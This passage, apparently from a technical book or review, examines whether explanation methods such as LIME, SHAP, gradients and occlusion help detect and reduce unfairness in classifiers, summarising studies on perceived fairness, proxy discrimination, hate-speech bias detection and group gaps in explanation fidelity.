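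Dodge and colleagues asked participants only for ratings after showing them an explanation. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured both ratings and decisions. They recruited 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for every correct answer. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. A third saw no explanation, and the others saw LIME highlights from one of two models.

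One model used only words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used only words associated with gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "dance". Schoeffer and colleagues used logistic regression for both models so that the highlights would be faithful, and they selected biographies on which the models agreed. Eight of the recommendations were right. The six wrong ones all followed the gender stereotype, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

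The highlights changed perceived fairness, which averaged 3.53 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the model with job-related words and 2.54 for the model with gendered words. Participants who saw gendered highlights also had a rejection rate 4.5 percentage points higher, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga. Those who gave the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52 per cent of the recommendations, and those who gave the highest rejected 31 per cent. Participants rated fairness after the task, so some may have called the model unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

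The extra rejections did not make the decisions more accurate. Participants were right 59.5 per cent of the time without explanations, 58.0 per cent with gendered highlights and 56.9 per cent with job-related ones. These differences were not statistically significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57 per cent of the time. People who distrusted the model rejected both its correct and its wrong recommendations more often.

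Even so, gendered highlights made the decisions fairer by one common standard, group disparity, which here is the difference between the error rates for men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3 per cent of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9 per cent of men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 10. Job-related highlights widened it, because participants became more willing to accept that a man was a professor, whether he was or not.

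A gap in error rates can shrink without any improvement in accuracy. Suppose people misjudge 40 of 100 women professors and 20 of 100 men professors. If they then misjudge 35 women and 25 men, the gap falls from 20 points to 10, but there are still 60 errors. The experiment had a similar result. Errors about women professors fell and errors about men professors rose, because participants rejected stereotyped recommendations without being able to tell which were wrong.

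Sharing the same number of errors more equally has some value if one group would otherwise bear most of them, though whether it counts as progress depends on what one wants from fairness. The benefit also depended on which mistakes the model made more often. If it had more often misclassified male professors as teachers, the same tendency to reject stereotyped recommendations would have widened the gap.

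Perceived fairness was also a poor guide to outcomes. The two models made identical recommendations, so on these biographies both models had the same error rates for men and for women. Participants had reason to rate the models differently, because the questions were about the procedure and only one model relied on gendered words. But the gap in participants' decisions was larger when they saw the highlights that looked fairer, even though those highlights were faithful. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers direct information about how fairly the system treats individuals or groups. Error rates for each group would be one example, and highlights on a single biography can't provide them.

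## Using explanations to find and reduce unfairness

An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model discriminates against women might explain its decisions and look at the score for gender. Concluding that the model is fair because the score is close to zero assumes both that a low score means the model doesn't use gender and that a model that doesn't use gender treats women fairly. Either assumption can be false even when the other is true.

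Researchers have often been optimistic about such audits. The 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* suggested that explanations could reveal hidden correlations between protected attributes and other inputs. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concluded that explainability "strongly supports" fairness. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and identified seven typical claims about how explanations benefit fairness, but found that they needed important caveats.

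Little experimental evidence supported the optimism, at least for text. In *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022) listed only seven studies that had used explanations to uncover bias in language models, almost all of them about hate speech. Most of the papers in their literature search explained just a few examples to illustrate a bias.

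### From a low score to a fair model

In earlier examples, a feature that affected the output got a score at or near zero. Averaging scores over many people can also cause this. Suppose a linear model subtracts 2 from the logit of everyone in a group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants. If the features are independent, the SHAP score for group membership is −1.9 for each member and 0.1 for everyone else. The average absolute score is 0.05 × 1.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.19, about a tenth of the penalty. In a ranking by global importance, membership would come below a feature that moves everyone's logit by 0.5. Developers can also build models whose explanations hide discrimination, like the models in the test of AXE.

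A model that ignores a protected attribute may still use a proxy for it. Suppose a lender's model never receives applicants' race, but approves everyone from one district and refuses everyone from another. If 80 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of black applicants live in the first district, those are also the two groups' approval rates. A faithful explanation would show that every decision depended on the district and not on race. Balkır and colleagues observe that researchers mostly use explanations to check whether a model relies on explicit signs of a protected attribute, such as gendered pronouns. They compare this to "fairness through unawareness", the much-criticised idea that a model is fair if it doesn't take the attribute into account.

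Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, trained a network on the Adult data set, from the 1994 American census, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. On 500 test cases, race had an average SHAP importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education and 0.688 for marital status. But the demographic parity ratio for race, which is the lower group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the higher group's, was 0.564. At that ratio, if the network predicted a high income for 25 per cent of one group, it would do so for only about 14 per cent of the other.

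Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race influenced the predictions through correlated features, but they did not test which ones. Their tool also divides each attribute into two groups, which they say is unsuitable for attributes with more than two values, and race has five in this data set. If 30 per cent of one group and 17 per cent of the other really had high incomes, a perfect model would have a ratio of 0.57, so the ratio doesn't show that the network made more mistakes about one group. Still, someone who looked only at the SHAP score would have missed a large difference in how the network treated the groups.

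Deleting the signs of a protected attribute doesn't reliably make a model fairer. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, trained classifiers to choose between five medical occupations from short biographies. In one version of the data, they replaced gendered pronouns and titles with neutral ones and personal names with a placeholder. To measure how much information about gender remained in each model, they trained a second classifier on its internal representations. This classifier identified gender correctly 93.2 per cent of the time from the ordinary model and 65.4 per cent from the neutralised one. Yet the gap in F1 between biographies of men and women grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points. With only 1,000 test biographies, part of the increase may be chance, but the results show no sign of improvement.

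The same replacement worked very well on an artificial version of the data, in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. An ordinary model trained on these biographies got an F1 of 0 for male nurses, and neutralising the gendered words raised it to 61.5. The gap between men and women fell from 11.3 points to 0.4. Explanations would have helped an auditor in this case, because for most of the models they gave large scores to words such as "she" and "mrs.". Removing gendered words works well when a model depends on them this heavily, but the difference in the real biographies evidently had other causes.

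Balkır and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to two meanings of fairness. Outcome fairness concerns what a model decides for different people, and procedural fairness concerns how it decides. A CV-sorting system might be fair in outcome if it has the same error rates for men and women, and fair in procedure if it considers only skills. Explanations describe the procedure, while almost all standard fairness measures describe outcomes. Evidence that a model ignores gender therefore concerns only its procedure, and its outcomes need to be tested separately.

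### Testing explanations against individual unfairness

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, made the first large quantitative comparison of explanations and fairness in hate-speech detection. They used comments from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw data sets that mention one group by race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments containing slurs against a group, since a slur can be a good reason to call a comment toxic.

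They trained two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on the comments, and asked three language models, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whether each comment was toxic. They also tested versions of these five models with various methods of reducing bias. They excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the explanations attributed those answers mainly to the reasoning rather than to the comment. This restriction is important because leading language models now commonly reason this way.

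To measure unfairness in a single prediction, Wang and colleagues replaced the words that identify a comment's group with words for another group. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for comment $x$, and $x^{(g')}$ the same comment about group $g'$. For a comment about group $g$ in a set of groups $G$, individual unfairness is

$$\text{IU}(x) = \Big|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G| - 1}\sum_{g' \ne g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \Big|.$$

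If swapping the group moves the probability from 0.80 to 0.60, the unfairness is 0.20. The formula has a flaw when there are more than two groups, because it averages the probabilities of the swapped versions before comparing them with the original. A comment about Christians might have a probability of 0.80, which rises to 0.95 in the Muslim version and falls to 0.65 in the Jewish one. The average of the two is 0.80, so the measured unfairness is zero even though the model treats all three groups differently.

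They also measured group disparity in accuracy, in the false positive rate (the share of harmless comments that the model calls toxic) and in the false negative rate (the share of toxic comments that it misses). If $m_g$ is the rate for group $g$ and $\bar m$ is the average over the groups, then

$$\text{disparity} = \sum_{g \in G} |m_g - \bar m|.$$

For two groups, this is the difference between their rates. False positive rates of 10 and 16 per cent have an average of 13, so the disparity is 3 + 3 = 6 percentage points. Religion has a third group, which adds another term, so its figures are not on quite the same scale as those for race and gender.

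Measures of individual and group unfairness can move in opposite directions. The ordinary BERT model had an average individual unfairness of 3.17 percentage points for race. Adding copies of the training comments with the groups swapped cut this to 0.50, so the words for race hardly affected the model's predictions. But the disparity in false negative rates rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the disparity in false positive rates from 0.5 to 5.9. Comments that mention different groups also differ in their other words, and the model's errors may depend on those.

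Wang and colleagues then generated explanations with 16 variants of common methods. For methods that give each word a whole vector of scores, they used either the average of the vector's components or its length. A comment may contain several identity words, so they took the score $a_j$ with the largest absolute value:

$$\text{sensitive token reliance}(x) = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in I} |a_j|,$$

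where $I$ is the set of identity words in the comment. If two identity words score −0.30 and 0.10, the reliance is −0.30.

An explanation method is useful for finding biased predictions if predictions with high reliance also have high individual unfairness. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two separately for each group and each predicted class, then averaged the absolute values. The table shows some of the results for race in Civil Comments, along with comprehensiveness, which is the fall in the model's score when the top words are removed.

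| Method | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, length | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Input times gradient, length | 4.89 | 0.49 | 12.35 | 0.32 |
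| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | – | – |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, average | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect biased predictions effectively. They found similar patterns on the other data set, for the other models and in a small test on sentiment analysis. However, the strength of the relationship varies, with a correlation of 0.66 accounting for about 44 per cent of the variation in unfairness and one of 0.32 for only 10 per cent. No method was best for both models, so a developer would have to test several on their own model.

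Using a vector's length worked much better than averaging its components. The researchers attribute this to the average having to capture the direction of a word's influence, which the length and attention do not have to do. Direction is also unnecessary here, because a rise and a fall count equally toward individual unfairness. The result fits the experiments with planted words, where the length of BERT's gradient also worked much better than the average.

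Part of the success may come from the model's confidence and have little to do with the group. When a classifier is almost certain, a small change in the logit barely changes its probability, so both the gradient of that probability and the effect of a swap are close to zero. For example, adding 0.5 to the logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but 0.99 only to 0.994. Comparing the explanations with the model's confidence alone would show how much the explanations add.

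### Why the most faithful explanations were not the best detectors

DecompX, a method that tracks each word's contribution through the layers of a network, had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on BERT. But its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40, while attention, with a lower comprehensiveness of 4.50, reached 0.62. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness and bias detection, and advise against choosing a method for fairness work by its faithfulness score.

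This is a fair description of the results for BERT. Across the 15 methods they tested on it, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and bias detection works out at −0.04. For Qwen3-4B, however, it is 0.56, although sufficiency is only weakly related to bias detection. With so few methods, neither figure is precise, but faithfulness scores may be more informative for some models than the general conclusion suggests.

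The researchers give two reasons for the mismatch. First, comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the scores of all the words in a comment, while bias detection depends only on the identity words. A method could rank insults and verbs perfectly and still be wrong about "Muslim". Second, measuring comprehensiveness involves masking words, while measuring individual unfairness involves replacing one group's name with another's.

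The toxicity classifier from earlier shows how much the second reason matters. Its only input about groups is whether the comment contains an identity word, so replacing one group's name with another's doesn't change its output, and its individual unfairness is zero. But removing the identity word from the comment that also contains an insult lowers the probability by 0.44. An explanation that highlights the identity word is therefore faithful, but it would count as a false alarm under this test. The test also misses the classifier's fault, which is that it penalises comments for naming any group.

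How Wang and colleagues handled the signs of the explanation scores also affected the faithfulness results. Taking the absolute value of BERT's occlusion scores reduced comprehensiveness from 13.16 to 0.79, because the top-ranked words then included both words that support the prediction and words that oppose it, and the effects of removing them partly cancelled. The same change slightly improved bias detection, from 0.62 to 0.66. A poor comprehensiveness score here doesn't mean that the method mismeasured how strongly the identity words affected the output.

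Occlusion probably benefits from resembling the measure of unfairness, since both run the model again with the identity word changed and record how far the probability moves. But the resemblance can't explain the results as a whole. Attention and the length of the gradient leave the input alone, yet attention does just as well as ordinary occlusion on BERT, and the length of the gradient does better than either form of occlusion on Qwen3-4B. KernelSHAP also runs the model with words removed, but it does poorly on both models.

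However, every method in this test is used to predict the result of a swap that the researchers could carry out directly. Occluding an identity word takes one extra run of the model, and so does replacing it with the name of another group. An auditor who has a list of identity words and suitable replacements has little reason to estimate individual unfairness from an explanation, because the swap gives the exact value.

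### Choosing fairer models and training them

A developer might also want to use explanations to choose the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each trained classifier and four versions of each prompted language model. They ranked the versions by their average absolute reliance on identity words in a validation set, then checked the ranking against average individual unfairness on the test set. Some explanation methods ranked the versions well for particular models and groups, but none did so consistently.

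Measuring individual unfairness on the validation set ranked the models more reliably. For the prompted language models, the rank correlation with the test results was 1. There were only four versions to rank, so a random order would match perfectly one time in 24, and a measure has a natural advantage in predicting the same measure on the test set. But a developer choosing a model can use that advantage too, and measuring unfairness directly often takes less work than generating the explanations.

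The researchers suggest that methods of reducing bias change a model's explanations as well as its behaviour, which makes scores from different versions of the model hard to compare. A higher score for an identity word may still point to a less fair prediction when the scores being compared come from the same model, but across two models it may only reflect a difference in scale.

The researchers ranked the versions by several explanation-based measures and by their disparities on the validation set, but none of the rankings predicted better than chance which versions would have the smallest group disparities. Small samples may be part of the reason. If a validation set has 100 toxic comments about each of two groups, and a model misses 30 per cent of them, the standard error of the difference between the groups' false negative rates is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 / 100} = 0.065$, so a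 gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Explanations were more useful in training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on identity words to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}},$$

where $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average reliance on the identity words and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose $\alpha$ by a score that combines accuracy and fairness on the validation set. An earlier study had chosen it by accuracy, and they think this is why their results were better.

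The penalty consistently reduced the disparity in false negative rates, usually with little loss of accuracy. Its effects on the other measures were mixed. When the researchers applied it to integrated gradients to reduce racial bias in BERT, the disparity in false negative rates fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, and average individual unfairness fell from 3.6 to 3.0. But the disparity in accuracy rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points. The researchers also chose a separate model for each measure, so a single model may not achieve all the gains.

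Combining the penalty with changes to the training data almost eliminated individual unfairness. Penalising input times gradient alone reduced the average for race to 1.47 points, and adding training comments with the groups swapped reduced it to 0.001. Interpreting these results also requires accuracy and error rates, because a classifier that gave every comment the same probability would have an individual unfairness of zero.

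Training against an explanation can also make that explanation less useful for an audit. In the BERT models with reduced racial bias, occlusion and most of the length-based scores still indicated which predictions were unfair. Attention did much worse, particularly when the penalty was on attention itself. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developers used explanations in training, and also test the outputs.

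### People and language models as judges of bias

Wang and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people recognise biased predictions. Six annotators looked at 48 comments about race that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly. They first judged each comment's toxicity and then saw explanations from three methods. For each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The table compares the bias ratings with individual unfairness.

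| Method | Ease of interpretation (1 to 5) | Correlation of bias ratings with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, length | 3.18 | 0.12 |
| Occlusion, absolute value | 2.92 | 0.43 |
| Occlusion | 2.78 | 0.34 |
| KernelSHAP | 2.52 | 0.25 |
| Input times gradient, average | 2.44 | −0.08 |
| Attention | 2.26 | 0.40 |

The explanations that annotators found easiest to interpret were among the least helpful for judging bias, and the ones they found hardest were among the most helpful. The scores behind the most interpretable method do contain information about unfairness, as their automatically measured correlation with it was 0.49 on BERT, but the annotators evidently could not extract that information from the highlights. Four of the six annotators said explanations without signs helped them more.

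The study is small. If we treat the 48 comments as independent observations, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.39 for the correlation of 0.12, and from about 0.17 to 0.64 for the correlation of 0.43. The intervals overlap, so the order of the methods is uncertain. The annotators also saw an explanation before every bias rating, so it is unclear how well they would have done with only the comment and the prediction.

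Some biases are hard to see even in a faithful explanation. Balkır and colleagues describe a hate-speech detector that makes mistakes on African American English because it treats reclaimed slurs as insults. An explanation that highlights the slur would seem reasonable to a reader who doesn't know how speakers of the dialect use the word.

It might be easier to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B judge Qwen3-4B's predictions for 4,000 comments about race. In one test, they asked each model whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the prediction. In another, they asked for the five words that had most influenced it, and counted the prediction as biased if any was an identity word. For comparison, they flagged the half of predictions with the highest gradient scores for identity words.

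| Method of flagging | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness if flagged (percentage points) | Average unfairness if not flagged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B judges bias | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B judges bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B names five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B names five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, length | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

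When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged few predictions, and the ones it flagged were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better but still missed most of the unfair predictions. The half of predictions with the highest gradient scores accounted for about 98 per cent of the total unfairness.

Both judges are open models from 2025, and a stronger model might do better. But two classifiers can give the same answer for different reasons, so any judge that sees only a comment and a prediction lacks the information to tell which reason applies. The gradient, by contrast, comes from the classifier's own computation. A judge could overcome this disadvantage by running the classifier on swapped comments, but then the swaps would provide most of the evidence.

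### Whether reducing bias changes the explanations

Brandl and colleagues tested whether fairer models also have more faithful explanations, in which case an improvement in one might be a sign of the other. Using the biographies and cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they compared the explanations of an ordinary model with those of models debiased by several methods. On the biographies, their sufficiency score, where higher is better, was 88.5 for the ordinary model and between 87.3 and 88.5 for the debiased models. On the court cases, it was 77.4 for the ordinary model and between 77.0 and 78.8 for the debiased models. Agreement with human rationales fell on the biographies, from 52.0 to between 45.5 and 49.4, but rose slightly on the court cases.

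Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent. The sufficiency scores are weak evidence for this because the researchers calculated them all with a single reference model, separate from the models they were explaining. This gave them a common standard, but it tested whether the highlighted words were enough for the reference model to make a prediction, so an explanation could score well and still misdescribe the model that produced it.

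They also trained models to select a rationale first and classify the text from that alone, so it is clear which words the classifier received. This did not consistently make the models fairer. On the biographies, two of the three versions had a larger gap between men and women than the ordinary model, and the third had a slightly smaller one (1.7 points instead of 2.0). All three were less accurate.

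In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured faithfulness on the models themselves. They trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the human-rights convention a case concerned. To reduce bias, their method pushes apart the model's representations of words with opposite meanings on two dimensions of stereotypes, warmth and competence. They trained every version of their model five times from different random starting points.

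The intervention did not make the model fairer. The average difference in positive predictions between cases with and without words for ethnic minorities fell only from 0.119 to 0.117, and the difference for gender rose slightly. But the sufficiency of the SHAP explanations got worse in all five runs. When the model was given only the top 5 per cent of words, its probabilities changed by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.128 for the ordinary model. Integrated gradients gave a similar result, while comprehensiveness hardly changed.

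El Kacemi and colleagues then repeated the training with the word pairs shuffled, so that the pairs no longer expressed warmth or competence. Fairness again stayed the same, and sufficiency again got worse. The effect on the explanations therefore came from this general kind of training, not from stereotypes. They conclude that measuring a change in explanation quality can't replace measuring fairness.

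It is less certain that the explanations became less faithful. For the ordinary model, keeping the top 10 per cent of words instead of the top 1 per cent barely changed sufficiency (0.128 compared with 0.129). For the altered model, keeping more words made the score worse. This suggests that the score largely reflects how each model responds to a text that is almost entirely masked, and the intervention may have changed that response. The researchers acknowledge that masked texts are unlike the training data. They also say the experiment needs repeating with a method that does change fairness, since theirs could not show what happens to explanations when a model becomes fairer.

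### When testing the outputs is enough

An auditor with access to the model can check whether it treats two named groups differently by swapping the groups and comparing the outputs. If the data include group membership and the correct answers, an auditor can also compare error rates to check whether the model makes more mistakes about one group. Neither check requires explanations. The swap also works on models that reason before they answer, because it compares only the outputs.

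A swap can still miss discrimination through proxies. If an auditor changes only the race on a loan application, the postcode stays the same, and a model that discriminates by postcode will have an individual unfairness of zero. Comparing the groups' approval rates would reveal the difference. The idea behind counterfactual fairness is to change everything that would have been different if the applicant had belonged to the other group. Balkır and colleagues point out that such causal methods need an explicit model of how the features affect one another, which is particularly hard to build for text. Swapping words can also change a text's meaning. A comment about Christian services at Christmas becomes odd or false if "Muslim" replaces "Christian".

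The formula for summarising the swaps matters too. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari average a model's probabilities over all values of the protected attributes and calculate the entropy of the result, which is highest at 0.5. A model that gives someone a probability of 0.5 whatever their race or sex therefore gets the maximum score for discrimination, even though the attributes have no effect. Individual unfairness would be zero for this model, because it measures how much the swaps change the probability. The entropy formula may be why Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari classed all 200 cases they tested in a German credit data set as discriminatory, although the protected attributes typically changed the probabilities very little.

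Comparing error rates has other limits. Balkır and colleagues note that text data sets often don't record who wrote each text, and that inferring people's identities raises concerns about privacy and consent. The auditor also has to choose a fairness standard. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable predictions, while equalised odds requires equal error rates, and a perfect predictor violates demographic parity whenever the groups' true rates differ. An auditor who uses explanations still has to decide which differences between groups are acceptable.

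Explanations become more useful after a test of the outputs has found a difference between groups. If a lender's model approves far fewer applicants from one group, an explanation might indicate that the applicant's district has a large influence. The auditor can then change the district on some applications, or compare applicants from different groups within the same district, to measure how much of the difference it accounts for. The explanation doesn't have to be right every time, because the auditor can treat it as a hypothesis and test it.

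Explanations could also help when nobody knows which words to swap. Wang and colleagues reduced their list of gender words from 222 for each gender to a few pronouns, and the explanations still detected unfairness almost as well. But the auditor still had to suspect gender bias and know some words that express it. Balkır and colleagues identify this as a general obstacle, since users have to choose which examples to explain and therefore decide in advance which biases to look for. Some causes of unfairness also have no words to highlight. For instance, training methods that protect privacy can reduce a model's accuracy more for groups with little training data, which shows up in the error rates but not in a heat map.

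Equal outcomes may not satisfy someone who cares about how the decision was made. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and gives the other more credit for income. Popoola and Sheppard argue that standard measures of outcomes can miss this kind of unfairness, and that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a model is free of it.

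For this pair, comparing only the decisions would miss the problem. But if the model weighs debt differently for the two groups, swapping the group will usually change the score, even where both applicants are approved, and an applicant closer to the threshold could be refused. The auditor can find this by comparing scores instead of decisions and by testing applicants with different levels of debt. The auditor may be able to use an explanation to identify debt as the feature to vary, but needs the test to measure how much more debt lowers one group's scores than the other's.

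## When explanations are less faithful for some groups than for others

A faithfulness score is usually an average over many inputs, and an average can hide poor explanations for a small group. Suppose a lender uses a simple explanation model to summarise its classifier's decisions on 1,000 applicants. The explanation model gives the same answer as the classifier for 95 per cent of the 900 majority applicants and 75 per cent of the 100 minority applicants. Its overall score is 93 per cent (855 + 75 = 930 matches), even though its answer differs from the classifier's for a quarter of minority applicants.

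*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes how explanations that are less faithful for one group could harm that group. In the paper's example, a diagnostic model relies on irrelevant features such as the name of the hospital. The explanations for men show this, so doctors ignore the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for women wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

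### Two ways to measure the gap

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure fidelity in the narrow sense, as agreement between the explanation model's predictions and the classifier's. If $F$ is the overall fidelity, $F_g$ the fidelity for group $g$ and $G$ the number of groups, they define

$$\text{largest gap} = \max_g\,(F - F_g), \qquad \text{mean gap} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g<h}|F_g - F_h|.$$

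The largest gap is the difference between the overall average fidelity and that of the worst-served group, and the mean gap is the average difference between all pairs of groups. In the lender's case, the largest gap is 93 − 75 = 18 percentage points and the mean gap is 95 − 75 = 20 points. If the two groups' fidelities were swapped, the overall average would be 77 per cent. The mean gap would still be 20 points, but the largest gap would be only 2, because the overall average is closer to the larger group's fidelity.

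Chance also affects both measures. With 100 minority applicants, the standard error of the 75 per cent is about 4 points, and with 20 applicants it would be about 10. The largest gap among several small groups will therefore tend to look bigger than it is.

The direction of the errors matters to an auditor who judges the classifier's fairness from the explanation model. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

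$$D_E = D_B + (\bar\epsilon_1 - \bar\epsilon_0),$$

where $D_E$ and $D_B$ are the differences in approval rates between two groups according to the explanation model and the classifier, and $\bar\epsilon_g$ is the explanation model's average error for group $g$. An error counts as +1 for a false approval and −1 for a false refusal. Suppose the lender's classifier approves both groups at the same rate. If all 25 errors about minority applicants are false refusals and the errors about the majority cancel out, the explanation model will show a 25-point disadvantage that doesn't exist. If the 25 errors split 13 to 12, it will show a difference of only 1 point, although fidelity for the minority is still 75 per cent. Equal fidelity doesn't guarantee a correct picture either. With 95 per cent for both groups, errors in opposite directions could add 10 points.

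### How large the gaps are

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four data sets, leaving out the protected attribute. The table gives the gaps for LIME in percentage points. AUROC is the probability that the explanation model ranks an input that the classifier labels positive above one that the classifier labels negative.

| Data set and groups | Classifier | Largest gap (accuracy) | Mean gap (accuracy) | Mean gap (AUROC) |
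|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Income, by sex | Neural network | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | Neural network | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
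| Reoffending, by race | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Reoffending, by race | Neural network | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Gaps in accuracy were small for logistic regression, which LIME's linear model can approximate well, and large for two of the four neural networks. The size of the gap also depended on the metric. For the income network, the mean gap was 20.6 points in accuracy and 3.0 points in AUROC. For a decision tree that summarised the intensive-care logistic regression, the gap was larger in AUROC (8.1 points) than in accuracy (1.2 points).

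Explanations were often least faithful for the largest group. With two groups, dividing the largest gap by the mean gap gives the share of the data belonging to the group with the more faithful explanations. For the income network this is about a third, so LIME was less faithful for men, the larger group. Balagopalan and colleagues also tested decision trees and generalised additive models as explanation models that imitate the classifier on the whole data set. In 7 of 16 cases, the largest group had the lowest fidelity.

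SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used every feature. Because of the sum property, its scores always add up to the classifier's output, so they reproduce its predictions perfectly for every group. This doesn't show that SHAP is equally good at identifying which features mattered for each group. When the explanations used fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

Dai and colleagues, using other measures, found group differences more often for SHAP than for most other methods. They tested six methods on data about credit, school performance and reoffending, again with logistic regression and neural networks. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 were statistically significant, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Each comparison used only five training runs, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.008, and no single result would remain significant after a strict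 correction for 162 tests. The evidence that differences exist is therefore stronger than the evidence about which methods have them.

For faithfulness, they mainly used PGU, which adds noise to the features an explanation ranks as unimportant and records the change in output. Eleven of 36 comparisons showed a significant difference, seven of them for neural networks. Some of these differences may come from the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is less confident about women, the same noise will change its output more for them, and equally good explanations will get worse scores. Comparing each group's score with that of random explanations for the same group would help separate the effect of confidence from that of explanation quality.

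It is unclear how much gaps of this size affect decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer and found that larger gaps led to less equal accuracy, but this effect followed from the four probabilities they used to model the officer's choices. Two came from an experiment on beer reviews, and the other two were assumptions about how people react to poor explanations. The effect is also small. If the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, these probabilities imply a difference of only 0.7 percentage points in the officer's accuracy between the two groups, even when fidelity is 100 per cent for one and 70 per cent for the other.

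### What causes them

The most obvious possible cause is too little data on the minority group. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this and other causes on LIME in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, using simulated data so that they could change one condition at a time. The table gives the largest mean gap they found for each cause. In every case, that gap was for a neural network.

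| Cause | What the researchers changed | Largest mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept shift | How a feature relates to the outcome in one group | 27.6 |
| Covariate shift | How much of one group's range of values the training data covered | 4.5 |
| Sample size | One group's share of the training data, from 50 down to 5 per cent | 1.6 |
| Omitted variable | Whether the classifier received a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

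The size of the disadvantaged group's sample had little effect on the gap. For a network that didn't receive the group as an input, the gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5 or 50 per cent of the training data. With strong concept shift, hiding the group from the network raised the gap from 5.9 points to 27.6. This is probably because the other two features almost reveal the group in this simulation. The network can still learn a different rule for each group, but only as a sharp bend in its function, and LIME's straight line fits badly near a bend.

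Logistic regression had much smaller gaps because it cannot learn such a bend. If the two groups need different rules, the smaller gaps are little advantage, because the explanations are faithful to a model that is wrong about at least one group.

On real data from the Adult income data set, the network's mean gap between men and women was 7.8 points when it received gender and 6.7 when it didn't, the reverse of the simulation with concept shift. Leaving out nationality also reduced the gap, from 8.3 points to 7.0, whereas omitting a relevant variable had increased it in the simulation. These gaps are far below the 20.6 points that Balagopalan and colleagues found with LIME on the same data, using a different network and different settings. A fidelity gap therefore depends on the classifier and the way of explaining it, so no single value holds for a data set or a method.

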